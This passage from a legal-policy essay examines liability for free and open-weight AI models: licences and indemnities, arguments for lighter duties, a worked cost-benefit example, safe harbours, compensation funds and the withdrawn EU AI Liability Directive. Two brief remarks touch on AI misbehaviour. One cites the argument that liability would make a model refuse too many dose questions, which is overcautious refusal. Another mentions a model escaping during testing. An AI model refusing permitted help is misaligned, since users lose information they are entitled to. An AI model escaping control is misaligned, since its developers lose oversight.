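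The small firm could extend the protection in its own terms to its suppliers. The app's user would then have accepted an exclusion of liability that covers the company, though the limits on such clauses would still apply. A flatmate who borrows her phone would not have accepted any terms.

The indemnity is a greater danger to the small firm. Suppose the firm built its app on a model with terms like Llama's, and the injured user recovers €60,000 from the company that released the model. The company could then use the indemnity to demand reimbursement from the firm, even if the error was in the original weights. Article 15 does not prevent this, because it protects only the injured person. National law might. German courts, for example, are wary of standard terms that make a business pay regardless of fault. Not every licence has an indemnity (the MIT License does not), so a small firm has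 reason to check for one before it chooses a model.

### *Jacobsen v. Katzer* and free licences as exchanges

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) is the leading American decision on whether people who receive a free licence give anything in return. Robert Jacobsen managed an open-source software project for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company copied files from the project into a commercial product but left out the authors' names and copyright notices, which the licence required it to keep. The trial judge thought this was at most a breach of contract. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the requirements were conditions of the permission to copy, so someone who ignored them could be infringing copyright.

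The court also said that a licence can have an economic side even when no money changes hands, because people who release free software can gain market share, build a reputation and receive improvements from users. The company that released the model fits this description, so it is harder for the company to present itself as a mere donor.

But the court was deciding whether an author could enforce a licence, not whether the author owed users anything. The decision also doesn't justify treating the university group as a commercial supplier just because the model improved the group's reputation.

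Treating a free licence as an exchange can also help the provider. If the downloader gives something in return, the licence looks more like a contract, and its liability clause is more likely to bind the downloader. But a provider that argues this will find it awkward to claim in the same case that it owes only the lighter duties of someone giving a gift.

*Jacobsen* also let publishers enforce licence conditions through copyright. It is uncertain, however, whether copyright protects model weights, because a computer calculates them and no person writes them.

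### Terms that disappear between model and app

Licence terms often get lost when developers build on a model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for software that used any of 9,112 popular models. After checking that the code ran a model, they had 136,375 projects, which used 6,999 of the models.

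The researchers found a conflict between the model's licence and the project's licence in 128,568 of 362,424 links, or 35.5%. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had a licence written for machine learning, often with use restrictions, and the project had a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of projects built on such models kept a licence of the same kind.

The 35.5% depends heavily on the researchers' own table of which licences conflict. Two existing tables gave rates of 1.1% and 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the tables' lack of rules for machine-learning licences. The higher figure may include projects that did nothing wrong. A program that fetches the weights from Hugging Face when it runs does not pass on a copy, and its author may have meant the permissive licence to cover only the code.

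*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, suggests that disclaimers get lost as well. Of the 4,077 models it examined with an MIT, Apache or other permissive licence label, 95.8% did not include the full licence text. Even among applications built on models that came with both the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice.

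The "as is" clause is in that missing text. A software firm probably knows what "MIT" means, so a court might hold it to the standard wording. A hobbyist who saw only the label could argue that she never had a fair chance to read the exclusion.

### Whether a use restriction helps or hurts the provider

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) reports that 12.1% of models on Hugging Face had licences with behavioural restrictions, while 61.5% had open-source licences. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* and Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) both forbid unlicensed medical practice and require developers to tell their users about known dangers. A small firm whose app gives dosage advice without involving a medical professional may be breaking such a policy. The company that released the model would argue that it took care and should not be held responsible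 for a use it had prohibited.

The injured user could reply that the prohibition shows the company foresaw the use. A prohibited use can still be foreseeable under the Product Liability Directive. An American claimant might cite the prohibition as evidence that the company had reason to know of the danger, as section 388 of the *Restatement (Second)* requires.

The restriction on its own is weak evidence for either side, because many such clauses are standard wording. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into just 22 types, and *New Tools are Needed* describes a licence generator with 25 ready-made clauses. A company that selects the one about medical advice may not have tested its model on medicine doses. Foreseeing a danger is also not careless in itself, so a court would want to know what the company did next.

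The restriction would help a company more if the company had also measured how often the model gets doses wrong, published the results and acted on reports of misuse. The company would look much less sincere if its download page advertised the model's scores on medical exams. Since the 2025 study, a publisher has little reason to assume that developers will pass on its restrictions.

A policy may not bind the people who download the model. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, describes Thinking Machines Lab's first open-weight model as Apache-licensed. The lab's policy applies to anyone who downloads its weights, but the Apache licence does not forbid particular uses. A downloader could argue that the licence permits what the policy prohibits.

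Other restrictions protect only the provider's business. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that open-weight licences increasingly come with custom terms, including limits on volume and commercial use. According to Cornelißen's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the main restriction in Mistral's licence for Large 4, released in October 2026, is that companies selling hosted access need a separate licence. Mistral also observed that the model could make it easier to attack other people's computer systems, and planned to strengthen its safeguards over the following months. That observation would show that Mistral knew of the danger, but a restriction on hosting would hardly show that it had taken care over it.

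A safety restriction may help the provider most in a dispute with the small firm. If the firm built a dosage app despite a clear ban, it would find it harder to recover from the provider what it had paid the injured user. An American jury dividing fault between the two might also assign the firm a larger share.

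## Should giving a model away reduce the duty?

Under full liability, a provider pays for all the harm its model causes, however careful it was. A duty can be lighter than this in two ways. The provider might have to pay only for harm caused by its own carelessness, and not for every injury from a defect. Or it might owe even less than ordinary care, as American food donors do. Most arguments for a lighter duty support the first option much better than the second.

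### A giver has no price through which to spread losses

1. Suppliers should bear the cost of accidents because they can spread it over their customers.
2. Someone who gives a model away has no customers to spread it over.

Therefore a provider that gives its model away should bear less of the cost. Insurance is another way to spread losses, but The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, warns that AI companies may be unable to get it. The richest companies could cover their own losses, but new competitors might not be able to.

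One objection to the first premise is that liability also compensates the injured person and gives the supplier a reason to be careful. But it does little of either if the supplier is poor. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) explains that a business disregards any liability beyond what it can pay, so a research group with €200,000 has no more financial reason to prevent €10 million of harm than to prevent €1 million. Compulsory insurance would solve this problem better than a lighter duty, because the victim would be paid and insurers could charge less for well-tested models. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes compulsory insurance for advanced AI systems.

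The second premise is true of the university group but false for a company that sells hosted access to its free model, since the company can raise the price of that access. Rival hosts that run the same weights without sharing the cost could then take its customers, but the company accepted that competition when it published the weights.

### Benefits to people who never pay

1. Much of the benefit of an open release goes to people who pay the publisher nothing.
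2. A publisher that pays for all the harm but receives little of the benefit will hold back some releases that would do more good than harm.
3. The law should correct this by reducing liability.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers should be liable for negligence, but should be neither immune nor subject to general strict liability. In 2023 the Open Source Initiative, the Eclipse Foundation and other open-source organisations warned that the draft Cyber Resilience Act would discourage open-source development. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), an American civil-liberties group, opposed broad regulation of open models based on speculative risks.

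Gabriel Weil, another American law professor, disputes the first premise in *The limits of liability* (2024), arguing that AI developers and their customers capture most of the benefits while other people bear most of the risk. His argument fits a paid chatbot better than free model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples of what open models allow, such as adapting them to minority languages and running them on one's own device to keep sensitive data private. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 30 countries have public cloud regions with the chips that AI needs. In other countries, downloading a small model that someone else trained may be the most practical option.

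An old objection to the second premise is that an activity should stop if it cannot pay for the damage it causes. An English judge made this argument about a dangerous machine in 1880, but he did not account for people who benefit without paying the machine's owner. Ramakrishnan's counterexample is vaccines, which also protect people who never buy them. He thinks liability probably drove some vaccines off the American market, and he cites research finding that protecting manufacturers from lawsuits revived the market.

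The third premise is the most disputed. Shavell (2019), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, would keep strict liability and subsidize activities with wider benefits. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, takes the same view of AI. Ramakrishnan replies that governments could not easily predict the benefits of such a general technology, and that a grant would not change how a developer treats a particular question. For example, a developer that must pay whenever someone uses its model's information about medicine doses to harm themselves will make the model refuse too many questions about doses, however large its grant.

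That reply is convincing when someone misuses correct information, but less so when the model states a wrong dose, because having to pay for wrong answers gives the developer a reason to prevent them.

### A worked example

Suppose a company expects to gain €2 million from publishing a model's weights, because some downloaders will become customers of its hosted service. The release would also be worth €12 million to people who pay the company nothing. The effect on society depends on the expected harm, which is the sum of each possible injury's cost multiplied by its probability. Assume the company cares only about money and that, under full liability, courts make it pay for all the harm.

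| Expected harm | Net effect on society if released | Company's result under full liability | Company's result with no liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | +€13 million | +€1 million, so it releases | +€2 million, so it releases |
| €5 million | +€9 million | −€3 million, so it does not release | +€2 million, so it releases |
| €20 million | −€6 million | −€18 million, so it does not release | +€2 million, so it releases |

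If *G* is the company's gain, *B* the public benefit and *H* the expected harm, the release is worthwhile when *G* + *B* > *H*. Under full liability, the company releases the model only when *G* > *H*. Full liability therefore stops a worthwhile release when the expected harm is between €2 million (*G*) and €14 million (*G* + *B*). Above €14 million, it stops a release that would do more harm than good, which the company would go ahead with if it had no liability.

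A subsidy of €12 million alongside full liability would produce the right decision in all three cases. But to set the right amount, the government would have to know the public benefit. If it paid €20 million by mistake, the company would make €2 million from the model that does €20 million of harm.

Negligence liability can also work, depending on how much testing reduces the harm. Suppose the expected harm is €5 million and €500,000 of testing would reduce it to €3 million. A company that tests properly is not negligent and does not pay for the remaining harm, so it releases the model and makes €1.5 million, and society gains €10.5 million. Under full liability the company would lose €1.5 million and would not release the model. If the same testing reduced the harm to €1 million, the company would make €500,000 even under full liability. The case for a lighter duty is therefore weaker where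 cheap testing removes most of the harm.

Negligence law can also be too lenient. If testing reduced the harm only from €20 million to €16 million, society would still lose €2.5 million from the release. A court that asked only whether the company had tested the model would find no fault. To find fault, it would also have to ask whether a reasonable company would have published the weights at all.

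The harm and the benefit should each include only what the release adds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that the risks of openness should be compared with those of existing alternatives. If people would get the same bad advice from another free model, this release does not cause all of the €20 million in harm. But if they could get the same good advice there, it does not produce all of the €12 million in benefit.

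### No control after release

1. Once people have downloaded the weights, the publisher cannot see or stop what they do with them.
2. Nobody should have to pay for harm that they cannot control.

The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng has argued that liability should apply to products built for particular customers, not to the base models inside them. Ramakrishnan cites him as an example of the view in industry that developers should not be liable for misuse at all, and calls that view indefensible. The Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation, recommended strict liability for malicious use of openly released weights, which is nearly the opposite of Ng's position.

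One objection to the first premise is that the publisher chose to give up control. It could have given the weights only to trusted researchers and let everyone else use a hosted version. But other researchers often need the weights to study how a model works. Gomes also argues that restricting access without a supervised alternative may push people towards services with less oversight.

Against the second premise, a brake manufacturer has no control over drivers but is still responsible for defective brakes. Likewise, if a model recommended lethal doses on the day of its release, later events do not excuse the publisher. The premise is more plausible when someone else misuses or changes the model. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university obtains a developer's weights and carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. He doubts that the developer should pay for a wrong diagnosis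 unless it had reason to distrust the university.

Publishers' loss of control over released weights is a good reason to limit their liability for other people's conduct, but it has little to do with price. A company that sold copies of its weights for €1,000 each would lose control of them just as completely.

### Lower expectations

1. People reasonably expect less of something free.
2. A supplier owes only what people reasonably expect.

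The trade association techUK has argued along these lines. People may expect a free model to be slower than a paid one, but they don't expect it to give worse dosage advice. Someone who downloads an experimental model from a research group may well expect faults, but that is because of how the group describes the model, not because it is free.

The second premise ignores people who never chose the model. A child whose father asks a free app about her medicine has no expectations of the app. A supplier could reasonably answer that expectations should at least decide contract claims, where the person complaining accepted the free service, but that does not justify a lighter duty towards someone who is injured.

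### Providers gain indirectly

1. Companies usually gain from the models they give away.
2. Whoever gains from a risky activity should pay for the harm it does.

Ramakrishnan mentions "commoditizing the complement", a strategy in which a company makes something cheap or free because people use it with a product the company sells. For example, a business that rents out computers could gain from a free model that needs a lot of computing. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) note that technology giants can also use openness to entrench their power.

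The first premise does not cover the university group, so the argument must distinguish commercial publishers from others. EU product liability law already makes this distinction, though some cases are hard to classify.

The worked example shows a problem with the second premise. A company that gains €2 million from a release may decide against it if it has to pay for €5 million of harm, and the public then loses €12 million of benefit. But without liability, the people who are injured, such as someone poisoned by a wrong dose, bear the harm so that others can have cheaper AI, and they have no special reason to do so.

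Bryan Choi, an American law professor, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the publisher's gain. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), he compares the supposed immunity of open-source developers with the discredited immunity of charities, and argues that neither good intentions nor great public benefits remove the reasons for requiring due care. On this view, the university group also owes a duty of care, though it is not necessarily strictly liable.

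### Prevention is often cheapest before release

1. The publisher can often prevent harm most cheaply, because it can fix a fault once, before copies spread.
2. Liability gives it a reason to do so.

Suppose 1,000 firms plan to build health apps on the same weights, and each would have to spend €5,000 to find the same dosage error, or €5 million in total. If the publisher could find the error for €200,000, it should do the testing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for thorough testing and independent evaluation before anyone publishes a model suspected of having very dangerous capabilities.

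One objection to the first premise is that the publisher of a general-purpose model cannot foresee everything people will do with it. The firm behind a health app knows far more about its own users. But many people ask chatbots about medicines, so the publisher can foresee the need to test the model's answers about common doses. The firm can test its answers to the rarer questions that matter to its patients.

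Ramakrishnan raises a more troubling objection to the second premise. Liability can discourage developers from investigating new risks and disclosing them, because claimants may use the findings as evidence. Under strict liability, a publisher gains less from ignorance because it must pay for a defect even if it didn't know about it. But a damaging test result could still help prove that the defect existed. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

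### Exempting free supply rewards moving the revenue

1. If free models escape liability, a company can give its model away and earn money from hosting, support or advertisements instead.
2. The model is then just as dangerous, but injured people lose their claims.

The European Commission had a similar worry about data-funded services in 2015.

An exemption for free products would distort competition even if no company changed its business model because of it. A small firm that charged €5 a month for a careful health app would have to compensate injured users, while a rival funded by advertising would not. Companies might not change their business models just to avoid occasional damages, since they already have commercial reasons to offer free versions.

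The second premise fails if lawmakers consider the supplier's whole business instead of the price of one file. They can then protect volunteers without exempting an advertising-funded chatbot. This is a good answer, but anyone who accepts it has to give up the idea that free supply in itself deserves a lighter duty.

### Safe harbours for publishers who test

Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, compares donated software with donated food and blood. He argues that at common law, giving something away as charity did not change the supplier's liability. Legislatures later added limited safe harbours, which protect suppliers from some claims if they meet set conditions. They could do the same for software.

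*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary program in which private bodies, supervised by the government, certify AI developers. Certified developers would be protected from claims over their customers' misuse of their models.

For a free model, the conditions could include testing it on common medical questions, publishing the error rates and warning downloaders about known faults. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes comprehensive safety documentation. Its proposal draws partly on nuclear energy's rules against overlooking risks and aviation's use of outside checks. Such records would help the small firm choose a suitable model, and help an injured user if the publisher had broken the conditions.

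Publishers might do only what the list required, so a safe harbour should not protect a publisher that passed every test but then ignored reports of overdoses. The conditions would also have to be cheap enough for small publishers to meet.

A milder option is for the government to issue guidance without granting immunity to those who follow it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that voluntary government guidance could influence what courts consider reasonable care. A publisher that followed it would have good evidence of care but no guaranteed defence.

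### Duties that grow with capability or reach

Another approach is to ask more of publishers whose models could do more damage. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of open release that depend on demonstrated safety and the risks in context. A model that summarises letters might need little testing, while one that could help design a pathogen might not qualify for open release.

Some scholars would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities. American law already imposes it on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an activity's value counted against strict liability, but the third *Restatement* rejected that factor (Simmons 2009). A publisher therefore could not rely on its model's public benefits under the third *Restatement*, but it could still argue that the activity is common, because common activities are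 exempt. Shavell thinks this exemption is a mistake because it applies however dangerous the activity is.

Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw a clear line around dangerous capabilities. A model that can attack a power grid on its own is plainly dangerous, but one that finds flaws in complicated code could help either an attacker or the engineer repairing the system. He prefers negligence law, under which a publisher needs a stronger justification for releasing a more dangerous model. He would also let a jury infer negligence from a clear malfunction, so the injured person would not have to find the developer's mistake. Recommending a tenfold overdose would probably qualify, but a plausible diagnosis that proved wrong might not.

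Duties could also grow with the number of people who use a model. This suits a free chatbot, whose provider can count its users. It works less well for openly released weights, because a model with fifty downloads might be inside an app with a million users. The publisher could at least review its testing of the model if it learned of such an app.

### Compensation funds

A fund can pay injured people when nobody is liable or the liable business has no money. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) proposes guarantee schemes for AI, at least partly financed by industry, to pay claims that would be very hard to win in court. EU member states may already create schemes for some unpaid product liability claims. Weil's proposed AI safety fund would instead receive part of the punitive damages from lawsuits and spend it on safety.

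A compensation fund suits the university model because it could pay the user without bankrupting the research group. A levy on hosted services and advertising could finance the fund, charging companies that profit from AI while exempting the group. If every company paid the same percentage, careful companies would pay for careless ones, so each company's rate should depend partly on past claims against it.

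Ramakrishnan sees a case for a public scheme but asks why it should cover only injuries caused by AI, since someone poisoned by a misprinted leaflet needs treatment just as much as someone poisoned by a chatbot's advice. He also thinks it would be wasteful to make people prove a claim against a developer in court before the government pays them.

### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The EU came close to a more modest change. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault under national law. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link, which the defendant could then try to disprove. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, objected that people harmed by AI services would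 still have to prove fault.

The proposal mattered for free models because it was not limited to commercial products. The user of the university model would probably have to rely on national negligence law, where the presumption might have helped her once she had shown the group was careless.

The Commission announced in early 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Industry representatives thought the withdrawal could "clean up the patchwork of AI regulation", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that Axel Voss, the centre-right German member responsible for the proposal in Parliament, warned of a "Wild West". But Parliament's consumer-protection committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary.

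In July 2025 a study published by the Parliament recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*. The Commission formally withdrew its proposal in October. In December the Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

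The dispute resumed on 22 October 2026, in a parliamentary debate on global AI governance. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covered AI testing and development. She said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable.

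Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. She accused the Socialists and Greens of living on a "different planet" while European developers fell behind (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Support for further rules came from both left and right. In 2025, Voss and the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei had asked for the directive to be brought back (Agence Europe, *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*), and in the debate Voss called for international inspections, mandatory testing and liability requirements.

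The charger comparison is a little out of date, because the new Product Liability Directive already covers software. Benifei made a stronger point when he told Tech Policy Press that fines under the AI Act can punish a company without compensating its victims, and that proving fault and causation remains difficult. The directive also does not help someone harmed by a model that escapes during testing, if the developer has neither placed the model on the market nor put it into service.

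Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the Parliament that the Commission had supported the proposal but that national governments had been very reluctant. He said the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Parliament can ask for a new directive, but normally only the Commission can propose one, and the national governments would still have to agree.
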